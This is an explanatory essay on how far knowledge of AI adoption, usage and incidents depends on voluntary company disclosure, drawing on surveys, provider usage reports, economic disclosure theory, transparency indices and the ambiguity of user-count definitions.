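# How much of what we know about AI diffusion rests on voluntary corporate disclosure

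## What is measured, and who holds the data

The diffusion of artificial intelligence (AI) is its spread through a population or an economy, including how many people and firms use it, how much they use it, and for what. Economists track it to judge whether AI is changing jobs and productivity, and regulators track it to learn where harm might occur. Statistical offices in the United States and Europe now survey firms and workers about AI, but much of the most detailed evidence comes from the companies that run the products, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Most of that evidence is voluntary disclosure, which a company has no legal duty to publish and can stop publishing or redefine at will.

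The share of American work done with AI depends on how one measures it. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, gives three figures for the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code on request) for work in the past week. Workers used it for 6.3% of work hours and thought it had saved them 2.2% of work hours. The figures come from a quarterly online survey of working-age adults, and all three rely on memory. Respondents have to recall how long they worked with a chatbot last week, and then guess how long the job would have taken without one.

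No single organization holds all the data needed for a good measure of AI use at work. An employer knows the hours worked and the AI services the firm pays for, but not what an employee does on a personal account. A payment company has the invoice but no record of use. The provider, meaning the company that runs the AI product, can log each request as it arrives, which is far more reliable than anyone's memory. But the provider doesn't know how many hours the user worked that day, and a user who switches between three companies' chatbots appears in three separate logs. A good measure would require joining the providers' logs to a record of hours worked.

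### The parts of diffusion

Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, define adoption as a single decision to start using a technology, and diffusion as the accumulation of such decisions across adopters and over time. The traditional measure of diffusion is a fraction, Y = m / M, where M is the number of potential adopters and m the number who have adopted so far. AI adoption rates are fractions of this kind, giving the share of people or firms that report or show any use of AI in a stated period. The wording and the period both affect the rate. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, count everyone who says yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", which is a looser test than use in the past week.

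The fraction of adopters doesn't measure how much each adopter uses a technology. As Comin and Mestieri point out, a company counts as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. For credit cards, they address this by counting transactions per person, which equals the share of people who have a card multiplied by the average number of transactions per cardholder. American work hours can be split the same way. If users and non-users work equally long weeks, then 6.3% of hours spread over 39.2% of workers means that the average user has AI help for about 16% of working time. In late 2024, the same calculation (4.1% of hours, 28.2% of workers) gave between 14 and 15%. Most of the growth in AI-assisted hours therefore came from new users, with only a modest rise in how much each one used the tools.

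Reach and intensity are still too coarse for most purposes, so it helps to separate six things that people tend to group together as "AI use".

Access is whether someone can get to an AI product, which depends on devices, connections, price and (at work) the employer's permission. Adoption rates measure any use, but it is not always clear what counts as use. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* warns that people may not count AI embedded in other software, such as autocomplete. Frequency is how often people use AI. Among workers who had reported using AI for at least one of eleven tasks, about 24% had used it at work every day in the last week, 46% on some days, and 30% not at all, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).

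Depth is how much of a job the AI does, from fixing a sentence to writing the whole program. Purpose is what people want from it. Surveys can measure both only in broad categories, whereas users' conversations with the AI contain the detail. Even results drawn from conversations are not fully comparable across companies. According to *Where can AI be used?* (2026), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all had language models sort users' conversations into categories from O*NET, the US catalogue of occupations and their tasks, but they reported the results at different levels of detail.

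An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Unlike the other things measured, it can be counted only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to the AI and tells someone. A provider's log may contain the conversation that preceded an injury but no record of the injury.

### Why the records sit with the providers

The spread of older technologies was easier to measure. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) covers 104 technologies in 161 countries over about two hundred years, and draws largely on existing statistical compilations. It measures equipment (the tonnage of sailing ships), output (tonnes of steel from a particular kind of furnace) or users (households that subscribe to cable television). Ports and steel mills kept such counts for their own purposes, and statisticians could collect them afterwards. Cable companies also held their own subscriber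 lists, but a household either subscribes or doesn't, so the number means about the same thing from one company to the next.

AI has no natural unit to count. Lee (2026), in *Position*, contrasts it with industrial robots, which do fairly specific tasks and which researchers can count and sort by function. We learn little from counting general-purpose AI systems, because what matters is how people use them, and that varies even between workers with the same job title. The companies that run AI products hold the evidence on this in their usage data, the records of what users do with each product. Lee describes much of this data as proprietary, inconsistently logged or buried inside larger IT systems.

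Outsiders also cannot simply collect the data themselves. Researchers can collect much of what people do on social media because it happens in public. But the policy researcher Gabriel Nicholas notes that people mostly use general-purpose AI in private, one-on-one exchanges. Normally, only the user and the provider have a record of these. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the stories people write with chatbots, states that the companies that own the models also own and guard the data.

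Researchers ask the companies for data or use what the companies have already published. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analyses 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Anthropic staff ran them through the company's own analysis tool, after the company had removed conversations that broke its usage policies (fewer than 5%). The cut is small and understandable, but it removes the material that a researcher studying misuse would want. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compares AI use across countries using three sets of national figures, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

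Independent collections of AI conversations are small. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, for which university researchers and others pooled seven datasets, totaling 24,521 conversations that 5,000 people had agreed to share. Anthropic and OpenAI each used about a million conversations, roughly forty times as many, for the studies compared in *Where can AI be used?* Anka Reuel, who co-leads the Observatory, says of the companies' reports, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

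### Four grades of dependence

Not every figure depends on the companies to the same degree. Four grades cover nearly all of them: volunteered, required, outside and forced out.

A volunteered figure is one that only the company can produce and that it chooses to publish. User counts are the most familiar example, but reports on usage logs are more informative. OpenAI's Signals series (2026) gives quarterly updates on how people use ChatGPT. It reports shares of messages and country rankings rather than totals, covers only consumer use, and excludes users who declare an age under 18 or have opted out of having their data used for training. There are decent privacy reasons for some of these limits, but OpenAI chose the measure, the population and the schedule, and could choose others next year. Volunteered figures can also be methodologically careful. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang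 and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share of the working-age population that uses AI in 147 economies, adjusting for access to devices. The estimate is based on Microsoft's telemetry, the data that software sends back to its maker, and nobody without that telemetry can rerun it.

Even when a law or an order requires companies to report figures, they still define or redact part of what the public sees. The best examples come from self-driving cars. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. It covers automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task within set conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver stays attentive. Companies may ask the agency to withhold three fields as confidential business information: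 the version of the system, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened, which is often what a reader would most like to have.

California's disengagement reports leave companies a different kind of discretion. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human control during a test. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives a definition that covers both failures of the technology and moments when safe operation requires the test driver to take over. The company testing the car judges whether safe operation required the driver to take over.

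Outside figures come from people who don't need an AI company's cooperation. Statistical offices survey firms, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares the U.S. Census Bureau's survey with the one that Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, coordinates in 32 countries. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, looks for payments to AI companies among more than 85,000 American businesses. The OECD.AI team's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses estimates of web traffic. Incident databases are also outside sources because their editors work largely from press reports, though those reports may depend on what a company admits. Publishers that are independent of AI companies can still have a stake in the results. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) compared four series on business use and found that different definitions explained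 part of the disagreement. The remaining differences were in the direction one would predict from each publisher's financial position.

Some usage figures reach the public through courts, investigators or leaks rather than voluntary disclosure. 9to5Google's *Gemini has 350 million monthly users, Google reveals in court hearing* reports that a slide in an antitrust case against Google put the Gemini chatbot's active users at 350 million a month and 35 million a day in March 2025. An active user is someone who used the chatbot at least once in the period. The two numbers are rarely available together, and the tenfold gap shows how much larger a company can make its user base look by choosing the period. Figures disclosed in court aren't necessarily neutral, though. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot claims 350 million users* cautions that Google, on trial over its dominance of search, probably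 had an interest in looking small.

The table sorts the main indicators into these grades. In the last column, "denominator" means the total against which events or users are counted.

| Indicator | Grade | Who publishes it | How often | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User counts | Volunteered, occasionally forced out | AI companies | When they choose | Usually none |
| Usage reports | Volunteered | AI companies | OpenAI: quarterly; others vary | OpenAI: messages, total not given; Misra and colleagues: working-age population |
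| Worker surveys | Outside | Bick and colleagues, among others | Quarterly | Employed adults aged 18–64 |
| Firm surveys | Outside | Census Bureau; Eurostat | Every two weeks; yearly | Firms in the surveyed population |
| Card-spending indices | Outside | Ramp | Monthly | Businesses that use Ramp |
| Incident databases | Outside | Research and non-profit groups | As cases come in | None |
| Disengagement reports | Required, until California's April 2026 rules dropped them | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | Yearly | Test miles |
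| Crash reports | Required, with redactions | NHTSA | Monthly | None |

### Denominators, selection and breaks

NHTSA's crash reports can't be used on their own to calculate crash rates, because the agency does not make companies report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. A company with twice as many crashes as its rival may have driven ten times as far. The manufacturers have the mileage, but in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May of that year, NHTSA declined to add it to the crash reports. The agency reasoned that the crash-reporting order serves as an early warning of defects, and that investigators can ask for mileage when they need it. That seems reasonable for finding defects, but anyone who wants to know which cars are safer needs the mileage too.

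Ramp counts a business as an AI adopter in any month in which it pays for an AI product. TechInformed reported that 56% of the US businesses in Ramp's data counted as adopters in July 2026, against 22% in the Census Bureau's survey. The two definitions differ, but mostly in ways that should make Ramp's figure lower. Free tools and employees' personal accounts don't appear in a firm's payments, but the firm can report them to the Census Bureau. Unused paid subscriptions have the opposite effect. Selection bias, in which the observed cases differ systematically from the unobserved ones, may explain the gap. Businesses that choose Ramp are probably keener on new software than the average US business. Ramp says that surveys miss much real adoption, and both explanations could be true.

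A series break is a change of definition or method that makes earlier and later figures incomparable. Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about use in "any of its business functions" instead, and measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed attributes the jump to the new wording, which also covers marketing, administration and finance, rather than to a sudden increase in AI use.

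Breaks in a data series are an old problem, and researchers can sometimes repair them. The Danish count of ships left out ferries and fishing vessels until 1831 and included them afterwards. Both counts survive for 1831, so Comin and Hobijn could use the overlap to adjust the earlier years. A company that changes its definition of an active user could make the same repair possible by publishing one month's figure under both definitions, but it has no obligation to do so when the figure is voluntary.

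## Why companies publish some figures and withhold others

A company normally knows its own figures before it decides whether to publish them, so it can announce good numbers and withhold poor ones, leaving outsiders to see only what it announces. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, mostly for shares and consumer goods. Their first, surprisingly optimistic result was that, under certain conditions, a company gains nothing by withholding figures. AI companies obviously do withhold a lot, so the useful parts of the theory are the conditions and what happens to the published figures when one of them fails.

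### When silence counts as bad news

Economists call the optimistic result unravelling and credit it to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* models a salesman who can reveal or withhold what he knows about a product. Buyers in the model expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable. The seller of a good product therefore wants to prove its quality, and *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that the seller of a bad one can't truthfully make the same disclosure.

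*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Smith, explains the logic using students' grades. Suppose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 and employers can check any transcript. At first, only students with 3.8 or more show theirs. An employer who sees no transcript then assumes the average of everyone else, which is 2.9, so students above 2.9 gain by showing theirs too. The remaining students lie between 2.0 and 2.9, so the employer assumes 2.45, and everyone above 2.45 has a reason to disclose. The next guess is about 2.23. Each round halves the gap between the employer's guess and 2.0, until only a student with a 2.0 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

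The chain can't stop partway. Students who stay silent are judged by their group's average, which is always lower than the best grade among them, so the student with that grade does better by revealing it. The even spread of grades makes the arithmetic easy, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

When an employer guesses that a student who withholds a transcript has bad grades, that is an adverse inference, the conclusion that a party stays silent because the facts are unfavourable to it. (The Workforce Transparency Act bans drawing one.) Without that inference, a weak student loses nothing by hiding the transcript. The argument also requires that students have transcripts, that the employer knows they do, that showing one costs nothing, and that nobody can forge one.

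### Two reasons to stay silent

Suppose that publishing costs something. Robert Verrecchia built this case into a model in 1983, and Smith gives a simplified version. Put each firm's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, with firms spread evenly along it, and let c be the cost of publishing. A firm publishes only if its quality, less the cost, beats what the audience assumes about silent firms. A firm exactly at the threshold T does equally well either way, so

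T − c = average quality of firms below T = T/2,

which gives T = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, firms below 0.2 stay silent, and the audience values them at 0.1, which is right on average. With a cost of 0.4, every firm below 0.8 stays silent, including many good ones. At 0.5 nobody publishes. The higher the cost, the less an outsider can conclude from silence.

A company may withhold a figure because preparing and checking it is expensive, or because letting others see it would do damage. Dye, in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, calls information proprietary if disclosing it reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. Whether good news is proprietary depends on how rivals respond. As Smith points out, announcing a technical breakthrough may both impress investors and discourage competitors, so the firm has good reason to disclose it. Announcing strong demand also impresses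 investors, but it shows competitors that the market is worth entering. If an AI company published a detailed breakdown of which industries send the most requests, and for what, it would give rivals a good idea of where to compete.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information whose disclosure wouldn't hurt the business, such as forecasts of annual earnings. In his model, they can do this because investors may not know whether a manager has a forecast. Some managers have nothing to report and can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

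The arithmetic is worth doing, because it shows how far published figures can drift from the truth without anyone lying. Again let quality run evenly from 0 to 1, and let a share q of firms have no evidence of their own quality. Publishing is free, and firms with evidence publish if their quality is above some threshold t. The silent firms are then a mixture. Firms without evidence make up q of the total and have an average quality of 1/2. Firms with evidence below t make up (1 − q)t of the total and have an average quality of t/2. The audience can't tell them apart, so it values every silent firm at the average of the whole mixture:

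[q × 1/2 + (1 − q)t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q)t].

A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well whether it publishes or not, so this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives (1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0, whose positive solution is t = √q / (1 + √q).

If a quarter of firms have no evidence (q = 1/4), the threshold for publishing, t, is 1/3. Published figures then run from 1/3 to 1 and average 2/3, which is a third higher than the true average of 1/2. Half of all firms publish, and the other half average 1/3. A sceptical audience that assumes 1/3 for every silent firm is right about the group's average but wrong about nearly every firm in it, because half of the silent firms are ordinary firms with no data, averaging 1/2, and the rest are withholding poor results that average 1/6.

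| Firms with no evidence (q) | Threshold for publishing (t) | Share of all firms that publish | Average published figure (true average 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.55 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 64% | 0.44 | 20% | 0.72 |

The most surprising result is in the top row, where just one firm in a hundred has no evidence but one in ten stays silent. This happens because outsiders can't distinguish the few firms that have no evidence from the many more that are withholding unfavorable evidence. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* shows that the threshold for publishing falls as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received the information. By that logic, a rule requiring companies only to list the figures they keep should lead them to publish some of those figures.

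### How well the models describe AI companies

Dye's explanation works poorly for the total amount of AI use, because everyone knows that providers log it. Smith suggests that when managers clearly have the information, costs are the likelier reason for withholding it. Developers whose models run on customers' own machines are exceptions, because they may know little about how those models are used. Dye's explanation fits harm much better, because a provider's logs may not show it, and when a company discloses no incidents, outsiders can't tell whether it found none or didn't look.

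Disclosure can hurt AI companies because rivals and plaintiffs can use what they learn. Tesla redacts parts of its US crash reports on commercial grounds. Legal risk fits Verrecchia's model less well, because the model assumes the same disclosure cost for every firm, while a company with many incidents risks far more by publishing its count than a company with two. Smith mentions this as a common criticism of the model. This difference in risk makes silence about harm more suspicious than silence about, say, revenue by customer, which good and bad companies alike might reasonably withhold.

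The assumption that outsiders can check a company's claims fits worst. Smith notes that an audit or the threat of a lawsuit may be enough to keep disclosures truthful, and companies with listed shares face that threat whenever they mislead investors. But no outsider audits a blog post about weekly users. If a weak company could safely claim the same number as a strong one, publishing the number would reveal little about a company, and withholding it would reveal even less. Companies probably rarely invent figures outright, but choosing a flattering measure is easier and legal.

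The models leave out the choice of what to measure, because each firm in them has a single number on a scale that everyone understands. A real company can choose between daily, weekly and monthly users, or between messages, tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and customers. Suppose each company has three unrelated measures of its success, each running evenly from 0 to 1, and publishes the best one. The published measure is then 3/4 on average. Every company has disclosed something and none has lied, yet this average is further from 1/2 than in Dye's model with a quarter of the firms uninformed. Real measures of success tend to move together, so the true bias would be smaller. To correct for it, a reader would have to know which other measures the company had looked at.

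Unravelling also needs an audience that notices a missing figure and thinks less of the company for withholding it. Often the audience uses another figure instead. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy consumption. In 53 of them, the journalist gave an estimate of 3 watt-hours per request or wrote that a request uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. The paper traced the estimate to a remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection with OpenAI, combined with a figure for searches that Google had published in 2009. Only 5% of the articles called for transparency or caution. Since an estimate like this may be too high or too low, a company is better off publishing its own figure only if that figure is lower.

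### What AI developers publish about their models

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, on transparency. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover the data and computing power used to build each company's main model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers searched public documents for the other six. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The average score was about 41 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each.

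The average transparency score had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the drop in 2025 comes from changes in how the average was measured, although Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes it as a decline in transparency. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators for 2025, kept only 9 unchanged and made several others stricter. They also scored some companies for the first time. The number of companies submitting reports fell from 14 in 2024 to 7 in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points, but it had also stopped submitting a report, so its score can't separate new secrecy from the effect of harder questions that nobody at the company answered.

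Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 and dropped all three in 2025. Luccioni and colleagues found a similar decline when they applied one set of categories to 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share whose developers directly reported energy use or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022 and then fell sharply. The researchers connect the fall to the commercial race that followed ChatGPT. This fits Verrecchia's model, since companies had more to lose by publishing once their models were worth a lot of money. The researchers also found that in May 2025, 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers reach many companies' models, went to models with no environmental disclosure.

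Usage is one of the weakest areas in the index. The companies averaged 25% on the five usage-data indicators, and six of them, including Google and Meta, scored zero. Anthropic scored 60%, helped by its studies of Claude conversations. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. Some companies publish the environmental impact of an average exchange with their chatbot, but outsiders cannot calculate the total without knowing the number of exchanges. A small figure per request is also the most flattering way to present energy use, which may explain why companies publish it.

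The index handles Dye's problem sensibly by letting a company earn a point if it states that it doesn't have a piece of information and names the party that does. This distinguishes companies that lack information from those that withhold it. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, stated that they lack key information about how customers use their models. Under the index's rule, a company can score highly without disclosing much data, which probably explains how Writer scored 100% on usage data when no company provided detailed volumes.

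Companies publish their models' test scores much more readily than the information needed to check them. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let others repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen. Only four companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results when the models came out. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, since capability scores sell products while reports about risks could increase a company's liability. They also suspect that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data.

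What companies stand to lose by disclosing doesn't fully explain what they publish, though. On the 34 indicators about how companies build their models, IBM earned every point and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Some companies do have more to lose than others, since IBM's small models for businesses reveal less about the frontier of the field than, for example, OpenAI's largest ones would. But if unravelling were at work, IBM's openness should have made its silent rivals look bad and pushed them to follow. The most likely reason it hasn't is that the companies have different customers. A bank that builds on a model takes on some of the model's risks and may ask about training data before it signs a contract, while someone who wants a picture from Midjourney probably won't. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, and the two companies that sell mainly to consumers, Midjourney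 and Meta, had the lowest average, though with so few companies this is only suggestive.

Several companies told the researchers why they would not take part. One said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Another said such transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to enterprises, which is hard to reconcile with enterprise sellers ranking at the top. A third said it was too busy to prepare a report. That is a reasonable explanation for a small developer, since the staff time needed to answer 100 detailed questions may be the largest burden of disclosure. It is less persuasive for giants such as Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which also declined.

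### When a missing record means that nothing happened

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House about safety, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the companies had published about keeping them. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched company documents from before the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the decisions, largely because the commitments were vague about, for example, what counts as "advancing privacy".

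A zero in this audit means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a promise. The company may well have kept it without writing about it, and only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. According to the theory, silence is most informative where publishing would be easy and would make the company look good, so those are the zeros to worry about.

We can infer little from a company's silence about security. The companies promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds.) Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could help attackers. A company might therefore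 say nothing whether its security is excellent or nonexistent.

A company that pays outsiders to report flaws, by contrast, has to advertise its bug bounty, or no one will take part. Eight companies scored zero on the commitment to encourage such reports, which means that most of the eight had no suitable scheme.

Even on security, a desire for secrecy seems to explain only part of why companies withheld information. When Wan and colleagues asked about protection against theft in 2025, 8 of their 13 companies had disclosed their measures, some for the first time because of the index. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. The companies in the two studies overlap only partly, so the difference isn't a clean measure of change. But companies that disclose something when a researcher asks can't have had very much to lose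 by disclosing it, and had no particular reason to write it down before then.

High scores also need careful reading. The companies did best, at 92%, on a commitment to label AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and got the points automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they would presumably have done without any promise to the White House.

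### When vendors choose what to answer

A government that buys software has more leverage over vendors than a researcher does, because it can buy from someone else. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks AI vendors to complete a fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions. Vendors must submit one to join the coalition, which keeps a public registry of the completed sheets. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 sheets and interviewed 19 vendors and public officials. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive).

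Vendors were more willing to explain what their products were for than to describe the training data. Of the 39 sheets, 16 got the top score for explaining the product's purpose, while 22 got the bottom score on training data. Vendors typically said they had collected the data with "proprietary methods" or had used "tens of thousands of images", without saying what the images showed. In 21 sheets the vendor gave no performance results, though most of these vendors did mention a measure such as accuracy. One vendor that did give a number reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". No vendor used a publicly available dataset, so buyers could not compare two products even when both had a reported percentage. Some vendors answered the question about performance with time saved, such as a 70 to 90% reduction in report writing, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the reports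 are correct.

This is to be expected when a company must answer but can choose what to say. The vendors' explanations closely match the theory. Several worried about public-records laws, and one said that an answer "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another would not describe the company's methods because "that's our edge". These are Verrecchia's costs, and the public registry raises them. The registry also means that a sheet serves as advertising, and smaller vendors in particular valued the exposure. In its own review, the coalition mainly checked whether sheets were complete and gave much less attention to whether the answers were accurate.

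Other vendors said they couldn't answer because they had built their product on another company's model and had never seen its training data. That is surely true for many of them, but a buyer can't easily tell a vendor who doesn't know from one who would rather not say, which is the cover Dye described. Some interviewees suggested adding a standard list of common foundation models for vendors to choose from. This small change would help, because a vendor who ticked "GPT" would explain the missing answer about training data but couldn't use the same explanation for other questions left blank.

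Officials don't always push vendors for more detail. One said that technical details didn't matter as long as the product solved the problem. Others wanted the details but doubted that their agencies had the expertise to interpret them. Vendors were sometimes more open when they had a good relationship with officials. One official recalled a vendor who gave imperfect but honest answers after learning that the questions weren't a trap. Such private conversations make it easier for vendors to disclose information, but the public learns nothing from them. The 39 sheets come only from vendors who wanted to deal with the coalition, so vendors with more to hide may be missing.

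### What changes when the law requires an answer

Annual reports offer a comparison with voluntary disclosure, because companies must describe their main risks in them. American public companies file a yearly report called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a false or incomplete filing can lead to fines, lawsuits or criminal charges. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these filings, from over 7,000 companies, for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers checked 385 matches by hand and found only 2 that had nothing to do with AI.

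When companies have a legal duty to disclose risks, the danger of saying too little affects what they publish. A sentence about AI risk takes almost no effort to write, and it may protect the company if a shareholder later sues. That would help explain why 26% of the companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, while only 7% did the opposite. Some of these companies may be worried about competitors that use AI, which is a legitimate risk even for a firm that doesn't use it. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also found that many of the statements were generic or didn't explain how the company would reduce the risk. The statements averaged 2.7 sentences per company.

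In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) measured how much of this text is specific. They used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports by 1,362 British listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Reports published in 2025 mostly cover 2024, so the British and American figures for the same business year are almost equal, despite the different methods.

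Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained what Jaworski and Sutton call substantive disclosure of AI risk, which describes a specific mechanism along with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. A statement that the company is putting £5 million towards making three AI systems comply with a particular law would qualify, but a statement that AI regulation "may affect our compliance obligations" would not. Among reports that mentioned AI risk, the substantive share has stayed near 10% since 2023, while the number of mentions has grown greatly. The 4.3% is approximate, because distinguishing moderate from substantive passages takes judgement and only one person labelled the passages used to check the model. Still, the gap between mentions and substantive disclosure is too large for labelling errors to account for most of it.

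Jaworski and Sutton offer several explanations for the vagueness. Annual reports may encourage cautious language, or companies may mention AI mainly to show regulators that they are aware of it. Specific statements could also create liability or alarm investors, which would be a cost in Verrecchia's sense. Or boards may not yet have the internal data to be precise, in which case it is common for companies to leave out details because they don't have them, as Dye describes. This last explanation is the most hopeful, because it implies that the reports will improve as companies learn to track their AI systems. The figure has stayed flat at 10% since 2023, which is some evidence against it, though the many companies that mentioned AI risk for the first time in those years would have held the average down.

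Companies' reports almost never describe harm from AI. The language model flagged passages about past AI incidents in 7 of the 9,821 reports, and the researchers read the passages and found that only four of those reports described a real incident. This must undercount what went wrong at more than a thousand companies over six years. Many incidents would be too small to matter to shareholders, and companies may never have recognised others as the fault of an AI system. Companies have good reason to omit the rest unless their lawyers say they must disclose them.

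Companies appear to disclose more when they have a stronger duty to do so. In 2025, 57.8% of reports from the London Stock Exchange's Main Market mentioned AI risk, against 6.4% from AIM, its market for smaller companies, which has lighter governance rules. Size explains some of this, since smaller companies have fewer staff to write about AI and may use it less. But 30.4% of the AIM reports described the company's own use of AI, nearly five times as many as mentioned a risk from it. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, boards should declare whether their most important internal controls worked, for financial years that began in 2026 or later. This could force some companies to be more concrete about AI, but the code doesn't apply to companies on AIM.

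## Company announcements of users, tokens and revenue

News stories about the spread of AI mostly quote three company figures: how many people use a product, how much text the company's models process (measured in tokens), and how much revenue the company earns. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the first two at the company's developer conference in October 2025. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) records that ChatGPT had grown from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million. Over the same period, traffic through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, had grown from 200 million tokens a minute to 6 billion. Users had grown eightfold and tokens thirtyfold, so AI seems to be spreading much faster when measured by tokens than by users.

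### What counts as an active user

Headlines about user numbers rarely define an active user. For its charts of how ChatGPT adoption has expanded, OpenAI counts users aged 18 or over who sent a message in the seven days before the month began. Another company could count everyone who opens the app. OpenAI's definition applies only to those charts, so the totals Altman announces on stage may follow a different one.

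The length of the period usually matters more. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot every day, 700 use it once a week and 2,800 use it once every four weeks, with the occasional users spread evenly over the days. The chatbot has 300 users on any given day, 100 from each group, but 1,500 over a week and 3,600 over four weeks. A rival whose 1,200 users all use it every day has 1,200 users over each of these periods. The first chatbot therefore has a quarter as many users as its rival when they are counted daily, but three times as many when they are counted over four weeks.

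OpenAI usually announces weekly users and Google announces monthly ones, which makes their figures hard to compare. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's figure was 1.2 billion, and Google's figure for Gemini was "more than 1 billion". Everyone who uses a product in a given week also uses it in that month, so OpenAI's monthly total must be at least 1.2 billion, and OpenAI is probably ahead. The size of its lead can't be calculated from these figures, because Gemini's weekly total could be far below its monthly one.

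The court slide put Gemini at 35 million users a day and 350 million a month in March 2025. Its weekly users could have numbered anywhere from 35 million, if the same people came back every day, to 245 million (7 × 35 million), if nobody came back within the week. People have probably come to use Gemini more regularly since then. According to IANS's *Gemini app now has 950 million monthly active users* (2026), daily users tripled in the year to July 2026, while the monthly count grew less than threefold even measured from March 2025. But outsiders don't know the daily count at the start of that year, so they can't work out the current one from the tripling.

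Companies also count accounts more easily than people. Someone with separate accounts for work and home may count as two users, and a family that shares a login counts as one. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that its models reached more than a billion "active users", which TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) reported as "more than 1 billion people". Adding OpenAI's total to Google's would also count anyone who uses both products twice.

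### Three dates for the same billion

OpenAI's early figures for ChatGPT's weekly users are consistent. dig.watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* gives 500 million at the end of March 2025, 700 million in August and 800 million in October. The count reached 900 million in late February 2026. On 28 July, The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to 1 billion, seven months after OpenAI's target date for reaching that number.

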